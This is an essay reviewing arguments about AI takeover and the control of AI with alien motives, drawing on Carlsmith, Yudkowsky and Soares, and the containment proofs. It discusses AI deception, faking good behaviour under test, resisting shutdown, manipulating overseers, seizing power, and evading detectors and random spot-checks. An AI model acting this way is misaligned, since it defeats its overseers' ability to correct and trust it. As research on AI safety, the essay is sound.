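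### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares turn these ideas into a prediction. Carlsmith reconstructs their core argument roughly as follows:

1. AIs built by anything like current techniques will have a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. What such AIs would want most is a world with almost no value to humans.
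3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could get what it wanted most, because it could take over the world and then optimise hard.

It follows that a superintelligence built by such techniques would take over and leave a world that humans would consider worthless. Orthogonality allows for the possibility that the first premise is true, and the fragility of value supports the second. Instrumental convergence explains why an AI that could take over would have a reason to.

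Yudkowsky and Soares often support premise 1 with an analogy to natural selection. Selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but it produced people who crave sugar and use contraception. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* explains that selection, like training, works indirectly and can produce strange drives that nobody would have predicted. Its reviewer suspects that the analogy obscures more than it reveals. The analogy leaves out the advantage that Carlsmith sees in training on human writing, which teaches a model concepts such as honesty early on. Selection also had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model and change the training if they dislike what they find. But they can correct only the faults they notice, and a drive that matters only once an AI has real power might not show up in any test.

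*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, criticises them for offering an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute. This is partly fair, because nobody can safely observe a superintelligence that has the opportunity to take over. But researchers can look for strange drives in existing models, and Carlsmith discusses what they have found. When he wrote, AIs had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons a person could recognise, such as trying to be helpful or to finish a task. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He also thinks that pessimists who count an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should count its good behaviour too.

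The human-like personas of language models also count somewhat against premise 1, but Carlsmith still finds a version of it quite plausible. Some of the models' written reasoning in a study of scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of a strange mind. He mainly disagrees with the assumption that an AI's long-term goals matter most for safety, since he would rather build AIs whose motives lead them to reject rogue actions.

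Reviewers have also found gaps in Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, whose reviewer agrees with about half of what they say, argues that two implicit premises matter as much as the three they defend. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of building their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. Defining intelligence as skill at attaining goals suggests that an intelligent AI has goals, but not that those goals are bad for humans.

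The central complaint in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* is that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things at all. When the reviewer republished the piece, he added an Anthropic experiment that might be early evidence for their view. Models graded transcripts after learning which judgement would lead to "punishment" for the author. About 74% of their judgements were positive when a negative judgement would lead to punishment, but only 3% were when a positive one would. If this shows that the models wanted something, they seem to have wanted to spare the author, which is not an alien motive.

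### Hibbard on conflicts nobody can trace

Carlsmith's reconstruction does not mention incomprehensibility, but Hibbard's warning about conflicts that nobody can sort out, which Yampolskiy quotes, connects the two. Two business partners with opposed interests can still bargain and inspect the accounts, because each has some idea of what the other stands to gain. A partner who could not tell how a proposal served the other side would be much easier to exploit.

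Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, used the warning to argue that machines should be designed with no interests of their own and with unconditional love for all humans as their primary emotion. This would remove selfishness as a source of conflict, but a selfless machine would still have instrumental reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it look after people. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, addressed part of this problem by proposing that machines add computing power only when their models predicted a net gain in human happiness. People who could not follow those models would have no way to check the prediction.

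Love is also hard to specify. Hibbard's original plan was to train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what they learned into more intelligent machines as values. Yudkowsky, who criticises the plan in *Magical Categories*, predicted that it would produce a universe tiled with tiny smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Hibbard's reply that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reports the same objection, that maximising smileys or paperclips is hardly a sign of intelligence.

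Hibbard is right that the AI would have no trouble telling a smiley from a happy person. But if its hard-wired values count both as happiness, that knowledge gives it no reason to prefer the person. In 2005 Hibbard changed the plan so that machines would constantly relearn the categories their values depend on, the way people keep learning to read one another's expressions. This is an improvement, but a machine that revises its idea of happiness needs a standard for telling a better idea from a worse one, and its designers would have to get that standard right.

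### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen thinks that the need to learn goals could work in humanity's favour. He points out that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, because somebody would have to decide whether to count staples, or clips too small or flimsy to hold paper. An AI with a goal of any complexity must therefore work out what its goal is. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and Petersen argues that this standard can be coherence. The AI adjusts its beliefs and its possible goals until they fit together, and treats none of them as beyond revision. This is his reply to the objection that an AI cannot learn its final goal, because any standard it used to correct that goal would seem to be its real final goal.

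Petersen then argues that coherence would draw the AI towards the goals of others. To carry out any plan, an agent needs its future self to cooperate. He illustrates this with Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks that someone so incoherent hardly counts as a single agent.

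Petersen argues that an AI that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and a distinct descendant, so it will treat both as heirs to its goals. It will likewise see itself as the heir to its designers' goals, and it will find no sharp boundary between the designers' goals and other people's. An AI built to make paperclips would then consider why humans wanted them and make useful ones. Petersen suggests that ethical reasoning plausibly consists of looking for coherence among all creatures' goals.

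Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way. The step from descendants back to designers, which he describes as his own addition, is especially doubtful. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because it already has those goals, but this gives it no reason to adopt its maker's goals, just as a daughter may understand why her parents wanted her to take over the shop and still become a dentist. Coherent goals can also be terrible, as Petersen acknowledges by citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. And the argument does not apply to goals simple enough to program. Petersen grants that if a company could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely enough, "we would still be in serious trouble".

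### Moral knowledge and moral motives

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, is another source of hope. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, notes that a realist may feel more comfortable leaving things to a superintelligence, since it is more likely than we are to discover what is right. But it would also have to act on what it discovered. Dung discusses an argument by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that addresses this with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motive to do it. If moral truths exist and a superintelligence can know them, and if moral judgements always motivate, then it seems a superintelligence must have a motive to act morally.

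Both premises have considerable support among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those specializing in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% internalism about moral motivation. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller.

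Dung replies by imagining amoralists, people who understand ethics well enough to teach it and to give others excellent advice, but who feel no inclination to follow it themselves. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, and deny only that they make genuine moral judgements when they say "ought". Similarly, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

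Other philosophers connect intelligence with ethics more directly. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, as humans can, and would presumably see that making paperclips is not worth so much effort. Peter Railton suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, based partly on evidence about psychopaths' cognitive deficits. Dung answers that such arguments confuse ability with motive. An AI that wanted only paperclips might be able to reconsider that goal, but it would normally have no reason to change it, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

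Humans sometimes change what they care about most, but Dung offers two explanations for why an AI might not. The first is that truly final human goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are a problem for this explanation because they put a cause ahead of eating. The second explanation is that reinforcement learning fixes an AI's goals separately from its ability to reason. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that goals and reasoning ability are separate but reject this account of training, since they expect an AI's drives to differ from whatever its trainers rewarded.

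Dung's reply defeats the claim that a superintelligence must be good. It is less effective against Petersen's argument, which concerns an AI that is still working out its goals and has no settled goal to protect.

### A morality that leaves humans out

A superintelligence that discovered and followed the true morality might still treat humans in ways they would reject. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, contrasts two traditions in philosophy. Followers of Hume hold that learning more about the world may change how people pursue their desires but should not change what they ultimately desire. Followers of Kant expect the desires of rational beings to converge. According to the essay, they might converge on something other than concern for people. Superintelligences might discover a cosmic purpose to which humans were irrelevant, and even a superintelligence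 designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set humans aside. Conitzer asks whether people would accept a true morality that required humanity to go gradually extinct and make way for a society of lizards. An AI that brought this about would be moral but not friendly, if being friendly means being reliably disposed not to harm humans.

The philosopher Matti Eklund considers a stranger possibility in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community that uses its word for "good" to decide what to aim for, as we do, but applies it to different things. Its members need not be mistaken about goodness, because they are talking about something else, which we can call good*. If we tell them that they ought to pursue what is good, they can reply that they ought* to pursue what is good*. Each side appeals to its own concept, and it is hard to say what could settle the matter.

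An AI might be in the same position. It could know every truth about human goodness, as an anthropologist knows another society's taboos, and still decide what to do by asking what was good*. Moral realism would not solve this problem, because there could be objective truths about good* too. Internalism would not solve it either, because the AI would be sincere and would act on its judgements. Eklund considers a possible solution, in which a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. If so, everyone who asks what to do is asking about the same thing, and an AI that reached a different answer from ours would disagree with us. Philosophers have not settled whether concepts work this way.

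Good* might also be a concept humans could not grasp. People could then watch an AI act on principle for years without being able to say what the principle was or when it would require the AI to harm them.

### The dog and its owner

Hibbard predicted that people would understand a superintelligent machine about as well as pets understand people. This comparison is encouraging, because it shows that one mind can be friendly to another that cannot understand its reasons. A dog cannot understand vaccination, or why its owner goes out to work, but a kind owner may look after it well all its life.

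A dog's owner still decides what is good for it, including whether to have it neutered and when to put it down. Dogs are also unusually fortunate. Pigs are intelligent too, but most pigs that people keep are slaughtered.

In Conitzer's thought experiment, ants, the weaker side, have somehow aligned humans with their interests, though he grants that real ants could never do this. In one version, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and then kill them. The ants cannot even understand what an anteater farm is. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they cannot use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die of an infection. In a third, a council of humans tries to decide what the ants would want if they understood physics, but has no useful way to ask them.

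Humans have an advantage over ants and dogs because they are building the AI and choosing what to train it on. But a dog owner's kindness does not show humans how to use that advantage, because the dog did not design its owner to be kind.

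## Arguments over whether alien restraints could hold

Humans choose how to train an AI, so they could train it to refuse certain acts without first making it share their hopes for the future. In a November 2025 essay, Carlsmith makes the fullest case that this could work even if the AI's motives were alien. He argues that safety depends on whether such an AI rejects rogue actions when it has the chance to take them, much more than on the future it would most want, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

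### Why a restraint might tolerate error

Carlsmith describes an AI's decision to go rogue as a balance of four factors. Its ambition, meaning how much it wants the power it could gain, favors going rogue. Its satisfaction with the best option that isn't rogue, its inhibition about the means it would have to use, and its aversion to the consequences of a failed attempt all weigh against it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares focus almost entirely on ambition. They expect at least one of an AI's many drives to be open-ended, so that it could always get slightly more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. That would give the AI some reason to take over, but it would be decisive only if the AI had no reason not to. Similarly, most people would like more money, which gives them some reason to rob a bank, but very few do.

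Developers can make it harder for an AI to go rogue by limiting what it has access to. Carlsmith expects this to work much better with AIs of intermediate ability than with a full superintelligence. His case is therefore stronger for the systems he hopes will help humans with later alignment research than for the superintelligence that most worries the doubters.

Keeping ambition low is harder, because customers will want AIs that pursue results over months or years. Carlsmith replies that few customers need an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe, and that an AI can work towards a distant result without valuing it for its own sake. The AI he has in mind chooses each action by whether it follows the instructions. If somebody tells it to make money for ten years, it pursues money because doing so is following the instruction. If they tell it to stop after two years, it stops,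 even though it will then make less money and may never follow another instruction. A builder has much the same attitude if he works hard on a client's house but stops when the client cancels.

Carlsmith also finds a gap in the argument that alien motives lead to disaster. Strange behaviour leads to catastrophe only if the AI meets the situations that provoke it and responds by trying to seize power. An AI that produced gibberish whenever it gained access to a power grid would have generalised badly, but it wouldn't have seized the grid.

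### Schmonesty and unusual cats

Carlsmith illustrates this with two AIs that differ in only one respect. The first cares about honesty, and the second cares about "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour in every training and test situation but not in some others. The second AI isn't pretending, because it really does care about schmonesty. Suppose honesty keeps the first AI safe, so that it won't take over using technically true statements or build another AI to lie for it. Carlsmith argues that the second AI might be just as safe, because schmonesty could also lead to honest behaviour in the dangerous situations.

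Human concepts of honesty differ in a similar way. Bob and Sally may disagree about far-fetched cases while agreeing about nearly everything in daily life. Somebody who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation has no special reason to expect Bob to lie in it. But Bob and Sally have the same kind of brain and probably had similar upbringings, which gives some reason to expect them to agree in new cases too. That reason doesn't apply to an AI's schmonesty. Carlsmith accepts that the difference between the concepts adds uncertainty. His example shows that an alien restraint could hold, but not how likely it is to do so.

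He makes the case more plausible by comparing two tasks. In one, an image classifier has to recognise a cat in a kind of photograph it has never seen. In the other, a system has to produce the most cat-like image possible. The classifier can succeed with a concept of "cat" that is only roughly right. A search for the most cat-like image is much less forgiving, because it looks for whatever gets the highest score, including any quirk that humans would not recognise as cat-like. This is the same problem as with the extreme optimiser that picks the option with the highest V and gets very little U. (Chatbots asked for the most cat-like picture just draw a normal cat, as Carlsmith reports, but he thinks a direct search for the image that a network scores highest may be a better test.)

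An AI that optimises the world for its long-term goals resembles the system that searches for the perfect cat. Carlsmith thinks a restrained AI is more like the classifier, since it sorts its options into those it may take and those it must reject. An honest person makes sure that what she says is honest enough and then chooses her words on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest sentence possible. Even an AI that did try to make each action as schmonest as possible might behave bizarrely without trying to take over, because power is mainly useful for bringing about later results.

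Carlsmith observes that pessimists have argued that value is fragile but have not made a comparable argument about restraint. Such an argument would have to show that a slightly different restraint, which produced identical behaviour in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. This leaves pessimists with some of the burden of proof. But restraint may still be fragile even if they have not shown it, and a restraint on a superintelligence would have to be far more reliable than an image classifier.

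### From safe situations to dangerous ones

In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith sets out what developers would have to achieve. He calls a situation safe if the AI has no real chance of going rogue successfully, and dangerous if it has one. There are four steps:

1. Developers get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, and check accurately that it does.
2. They make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour to mislead them about what it will do later.
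3. They study how its behaviour carries over from some safe situations to others, until they can justifiably predict what it will do in the dangerous ones it will meet.
4. They give it instructions that rule out rogue actions in those dangerous situations.

He is fairly optimistic about the fourth step, because most reasonable instructions would obviously forbid killing people or escaping from the laboratory. Alien motives cause trouble mainly at the second and third steps.

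Carlsmith gives an example to show that the third step need not be hopeless. Suppose developers train an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power and help with almost any task. The AI never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, during training, and the developers want to know whether it will still leave the button alone when it first meets one. They can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then test how the AI behaves with each group. If it never presses the button in these tests, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, provided it isn't trying to mislead them.

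The example works because Dolphins fans are so much like Jets fans. A real opportunity to overpower humanity may not closely resemble any situation that developers can safely test. They can study how an AI behaves when it gains a little power, but Carlsmith admits that the small version may lack whatever matters most in the large one. They also can't rely on learning from failure, because the first serious failure could leave them no chance to try again. He points out that people are sometimes right to be confident without a test. He is sure, for example, that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. But his friend is human, and Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a given case. He still thinks it extremely dangerous to depend on such minds, so he wants early AIs to help find an alternative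 before anyone builds a superintelligence of this kind.

### Routes that the restraint does not cover

Most doubters would start with the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. Suppose an AI's goal is to make as much money as it can, and it has a restraint against lying. It discards every plan that involves a lie and picks the most profitable one left. That plan may be nearly as harmful. It could, for example, involve deceiving investors with statements that are all strictly true. If the developers add a restraint against misleading statements, the AI moves on to the most profitable plan that involves no statements at all.

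A small calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose that a restraint fails to recognise a harmful option with probability *p*, and that each failure is independent of the others. Among *n* harmful options, the chance that at least one gets through is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the restraint misses 1 harmful option in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001), the chance that at least one gets through is about 1% with 10 harmful options, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. To reduce that 63% to 1%, developers would have to cut the miss rate to about 1 in 100,000.

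These numbers support the doubters if the AI wants what the harmful options would bring, because it can go through them one after another until its restraint misses one. An AI that only ranks plans by how much money they make could do this without resenting its restraint or setting out to defeat it. If power is profitable, harmful plans will be near the top of the ranking, and the AI will choose the first one that its restraint fails to remove. A more intelligent AI can think of more plans, which makes *n* larger, so the restraint would have to become more accurate just to keep the risk the same.

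The result is very different if the AI has no use for the harmful options. Suppose it settles on one plan for each task because the plan suits the task, and 1 plan in 100 happens to be harmful. If the restraint misses 1 in 1,000 of those, the AI does harm in about 1 task in 100,000. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of any harmful act is about 1%. The number of other harmful plans doesn't matter, because the AI never searches for them. A million tasks would still produce about ten harmful acts, but these would be accidents rather than acts selected because they give the AI power.

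The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. A thousand plans might all involve switching off the same monitoring system. If the restraint recognises that feature it will probably stop all of them, and if it doesn't it will probably stop none, so the overall chance of a miss could stay near 1 in 1,000 however many versions the AI considers. On the other hand, a shared gap is worse once an AI has found it, because the AI can use it again and its copies may have it too. (Copies can also differ in practice, as the uneven restraint of OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face suggests.)

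At a talk by Joe Carlsmith in December 2025, an audience member used the problem of search to challenge the comparison with cats. An image classifier does well on unusual photographs partly because it has only learned to sort the images it is given. Someone who searches for images that fool it may find one immediately. The questioner added that even two people who agree about everyday choices can disagree badly once they search hard for the best thing to do, because the search turns up strange options on which their values differ.

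Carlsmith agrees that this is a good place to look for problems. He hopes that restraint can act as a "filter on the action space", which would leave it less exposed to search than a goal the AI tries to maximise. But he grants that AIs which optimise for long-term results do have the problem, and this matters because he also expects people to want such AIs. He accepts that their restraint would have to block enough of the neighbouring routes as well, but is not convinced that this would be so hard.

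Carlsmith also replies that the objection applies equally to AIs with perfectly human scruples. If an AI has enough ways of taking over, some will break none of the rules a decent person follows. Alien concepts are therefore not the source of the problem, but the problem remains. This suggests that developers should also limit the AI's options and not rely on its conscience alone.

His other reply depends on where the AI's goal comes from. If an AI pursues money only because it follows instructions, and its concept of following instructions fails in a strange situation, its pursuit of money may fail too. The AI then becomes useless but not dangerous. If the AI instead wants money for its own sake and has a separate restraint against breaking the law, the restraint can fail while the desire for money stays just as strong. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay predicts that current training will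 produce the second kind of AI, with a restraint that is only an outer shell around planning aimed at results. The commenter would prefer to aim the planning itself at keeping humans in control, so that the AI's intelligence would not work against its restraint.

### How much a restraint should weigh

An AI might recognise that an action is forbidden and take it anyway, because something else matters more to it. For example, it might dislike lying but decide that control of the world is worth a lie. Carlsmith advises against trying to solve this by making the prohibition absolute, because an AI that gave infinite weight to not lying could become obsessed with reducing the tiny chance that anything it said would count as a lie. Two absolute prohibitions could also leave it with no permissible option, unless doing nothing is always allowed.

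Carlsmith's best guess is that a restraint should have a large but finite weight, enough to outweigh the AI's ambition without making it too cautious to be useful. A finite weight is not restraint in the strictest sense, because a big enough gain would outweigh it, and a superintelligence might be able to achieve bigger gains than any its developers had considered. Carlsmith's approach therefore also depends on the AI wanting little from power and expecting a rogue attempt to have serious downsides.

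### When the AI's concepts change

A restraint may also stop applying to the actions it was meant to prevent. An AI's idea of lying might depend on a picture of the world that it later abandons, as physicists gave up Newton's mechanics for quantum mechanics. For example, it might at first think of a lie as a false statement made to a person, and later come to see all its messages as ways of adjusting the activity of human brains. It might then still refuse to lie, but count almost nothing it does as lying.

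Carlsmith recommends that developers increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and then test it thoroughly before they give it any. He compares this to trusting somebody who seems very nice with the chance to kill you and steal your money, which is riskier if you first give them an untested intelligence-enhancing drug. He also thinks a restraint need not last all the way from today's AI to a vastly superhuman one. If an AI is restrained enough to refuse to improve itself without permission, it never becomes the later mind whose concepts might have changed. Each generation of AI would have to be safe enough to help humans build the next.

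The plan requires time for testing, and developers may not have it. At the December talk, a questioner described a scenario in which a company's AIs have just invented a new kind of AI that works differently from them. In the scenario, China has stolen the previous system, and the company's managers want a million copies of the new one in charge of research as soon as possible. Carlsmith agreed that a fundamentally new design would be a great reason to worry that old safety methods will stop working. He himself assumes that the AIs developers must align will resemble the ones they already know.

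In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith describes a case where alien concepts would be a problem even without such a change. People extend their concepts to new cases partly by doing philosophy, as when they ask whether their moral rules allow medical experiments on pigs. An AI might extend concepts in its own way, which he calls "schmilosophy", and still be honest in all the cases that matter. Classifying obvious rogue actions takes no subtle thought, but classifying manipulation does, because the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw and a superintelligence could influence people in ways that no human has ever had to judge. He thinks that an AI may need a very human concept of manipulation, and a human way of extending it, to avoid manipulating people. He had hoped to leave delicate philosophical questions until trustworthy AIs could help with them. Questions about manipulation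 may need answers sooner, since most advanced AIs will be able to manipulate the people who work with them, including the researchers trying to solve the problem.

Manipulation is a serious exception to the case for alien restraints. An AI that reliably refused to kill or escape could still persuade its overseers to remove every limit on it, while sincerely believing that it had not manipulated anyone.

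### Good behaviour under test

Unlike an image classifier, an AI with long-term ambitions might behave well in order to mislead people about what it will do later. Carlsmith considers ruling out such faking the hardest of his four steps, because an AI that is faking tries to behave exactly as a safe one would. Developers could stage a false opportunity to go rogue and see whether the AI takes it, but a sufficiently intelligent AI may notice and wait for a real one. A convincing test is especially hard to stage if the AI would go rogue only after great technological progress, because developers would have to invent the details of technology that nobody has built.

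To make progress, Carlsmith suggests that researchers study the ingredients of deception separately, without combining them in one AI. They can also deliberately train a model to deceive, to learn what to look for, or try to detect deception in an AI's internal workings. They should keep some of their detection methods out of training. If they train an AI until a detector stops finding deception, they may only have taught it to hide from the detector. A method they use only to check the result is less likely to have this effect, although repeated checking can have it too. Carlsmith says he is "very worried" about this step, and he assumes in his argument about schmonesty that developers have completed it.

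### Whether obedience suits an advanced mind

Some doubters think restraint goes against the nature of intelligence. They argue that advanced minds tend to want to pursue their own ends, and that a superintelligence would no more remain a willing servant than a capable adult would accept being treated as a child. Carlsmith regards this argument as a broad restatement of instrumental convergence. He finds it useful as a picture, but thinks whether it applies depends on the details of the particular AI.

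A more technical version relies on coherence. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, someone can charge it a small fee for each exchange until it has the item it started with and less money. Yudkowsky expects powerful AIs to avoid such losses by consistently maximising a single measure of value. An agent that refuses to lie today, even if this makes it lie more tomorrow, does not seem to be maximising anything consistently.

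Carlsmith replies that such an agent need not have circular preferences at any one time. Each day it cares about not lying that day, so its priorities change, but the coherence theorems do not include time and so do not rule this out. He adds that even if restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage, the size of the disadvantage matters. People who want to succeed usually gain more from charm and energy than from making their preferences impossible for a bookmaker to exploit. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence and restraint are incompatible, but it doesn't remove the ordinary conflict between them, since an AI that obeys the law will sometimes make less money than one that doesn't.

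Another questioner at the talk suspected that, over a long enough period, all AIs would end up disobedient. The questioner reasoned that an obedient AI lets people change its values, and some changes will make it less obedient, but a disobedient AI resists being changed back. Carlsmith answered that people can counteract this with help from AIs that are still obedient, and that obedience only has to last long enough to produce something better. He also doesn't insist on complete obedience. He can imagine an AI that acts like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something abhorrent but not trying to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down.

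### Trust by track record

People already rely on many processes they cannot follow, which suggests that an alien AI might earn trust by working well. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this kind of trust for computer simulations. A simulation may involve too many steps for any human to check, so if people had to check every step, they could not justifiably believe the results. Durán and Formanek instead propose "computational reliabilism," under which a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computation, meaning one that produces true results most of the time.

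Durán and Formanek borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, the next cup will probably be good too, but one lucky cup from a bad machine gives little reason to expect another. A few successes are therefore not enough to show that a simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence. Researchers can check the simulation's calculations against the mathematics and its results against measurements. They can also see whether differently constructed models give the same result, look at the past successes and failures of similar methods, and draw on expert knowledge. These sources must themselves be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of support ends.

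Their account challenges the second premise of the doubt, that humans cannot check for friendliness in a mind they do not understand. If reliability can justify belief in an opaque simulation, opacity alone cannot rule out justified trust in an AI. But the account supports only the inference that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely, other things being equal, to be reliable in a similar one. For a restrained AI, the most important situation is one in which it could really take power, and that situation may differ from every earlier one in a way that affects whether the restraints hold.

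Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and makes this limit clearer. He treats reliability as a propensity, so a reliable system would usually give the right result across an appropriate range of cases, including those that have not yet arisen. He describes a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify the people in more than 1,850 identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals. It scored about 95% on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that this still gives nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of his face, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not take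 into account.

A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although critics thought IBM had exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Hospitals could discover this by comparing the system's recommendations with their doctors', but nobody can make a similar comparison for how an AI behaves after it has taken power.

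Past failures are a weaker guide here too. Durán recalls the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Programmers changed their practices after such disasters, but a restraint that failed completely in a superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from the failure.

Testing adds a difficulty that espresso machines do not have, because a machine makes the same coffee whether or not somebody is inspecting it. Suppose that developers are unsure whether an AI is safe or faking, and that a safe AI passes every test. If a faking AI passes each test with probability *b*, then after *n* independent passes,

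new odds that it is safe = old odds × (1/b)^n.

If the faking AI always recognises a test, *b* is 1, and the odds stay the same after a million passes. If it slips up in one test in a hundred, *b* is 0.99, and 500 passes multiply the odds by about 150. A long record of good behaviour can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how often a faking AI would give itself away, and developers can't work that out from the record alone.

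Carlsmith describes an arrangement that could make an AI's record more informative. Developers would let the AI do real work and check a small, random share of its tasks, which neither they nor the AI could predict. Good behaviour in the checked tasks would then be evidence about the unchecked ones, because the AI would have no way to treat them differently. This works best for repeated misbehaviour that people can correct once they find it. If developers checked 1 task in 100, an AI that tried to seize permanent control only once would have a 99% chance of doing so during an unchecked task.

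## What mathematics says about trusting a mind one cannot follow

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every case at once. If developers could prove that an AI would never harm people, they would not need to follow its thinking. Mathematical logic limits what anyone can prove about programs in general, but the theory of computation offers ways for a weak checker to verify claims made by a much stronger mind.

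### No checker works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a checker H always gave the right answer. Somebody could then write a program D that takes another program's text as input, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if H predicts stopping and stopping if H predicts running forever. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts for it, so H is wrong and no such checker can exist.

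Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, carry this result over to harm:

1. Suppose that a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
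4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the point. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A checker can still count the lines in a program's text, because that is not a property of its behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to intelligence as well as harm, and conclude that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

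They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would have to solve the harm problem, so they conclude that nobody can compute one. To apply the theorem, they assume that the machine can run any program and that the state of the world, which it takes as input, could contain any program.

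The paper's definition requires the strategy to block harmful actions and allow harmless ones. A controller that blocks everything prevents all harm. One that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe also prevents harm, but it blocks some harmless actions too. The theorem allows for both controllers. It implies only that a checker that never passes a harmful program must also refuse some harmless ones, and it does not establish how many.

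Nor does it prevent people from proving things about a particular program. Anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. Even *On Controllability of AI*, which argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, accepts that people can verify a tic-tac-toe program completely from its source code. It also quotes Yudkowsky's reply to those who call friendly AI theoretically impossible, which is that their claim has to cover every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice.

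Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the simple machine of a given size that writes the most marks before it stops. No general procedure can do this for every size. When they wrote, mathematicians had not yet determined whether about 40 machines with five working states ever stop, though they seemed to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of these cases with a computer-checked proof. It confirmed that no five-state machine that stops runs longer than one found in 1989, which takes 47,176,870 steps. So mathematicians could solve the problem completely for one size even though no procedure works for every size, but doing so took decades, and these machines are tiny compared with any AI.

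Developers would have an easier task if they designed a program and its proof together. For example, they could put an AI inside an outer program that shuts it off after an hour and passes on only the word "yes" or "no". They would not need to know anything about the AI to prove that the outer program does this. Alfonseca and colleagues object that such methods suit only very restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. They are right that restrictions make an AI less useful, but they do not prove that every useful AI must be too general to verify. The bigger problem is that the proof does not cover what people do with the answer, and a "yes" can do enormous harm if the question was whether to release a new virus into the wild.

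Language models, whose weights come out of training, are a long way from programs built to be provable.

### What behaviour reveals about goals

Someone who cannot prove anything about an AI's program might try to infer its goals from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never determine those goals. They were mainly interested in machines that learn what humans want by watching people, but their mathematics applies to any agent.

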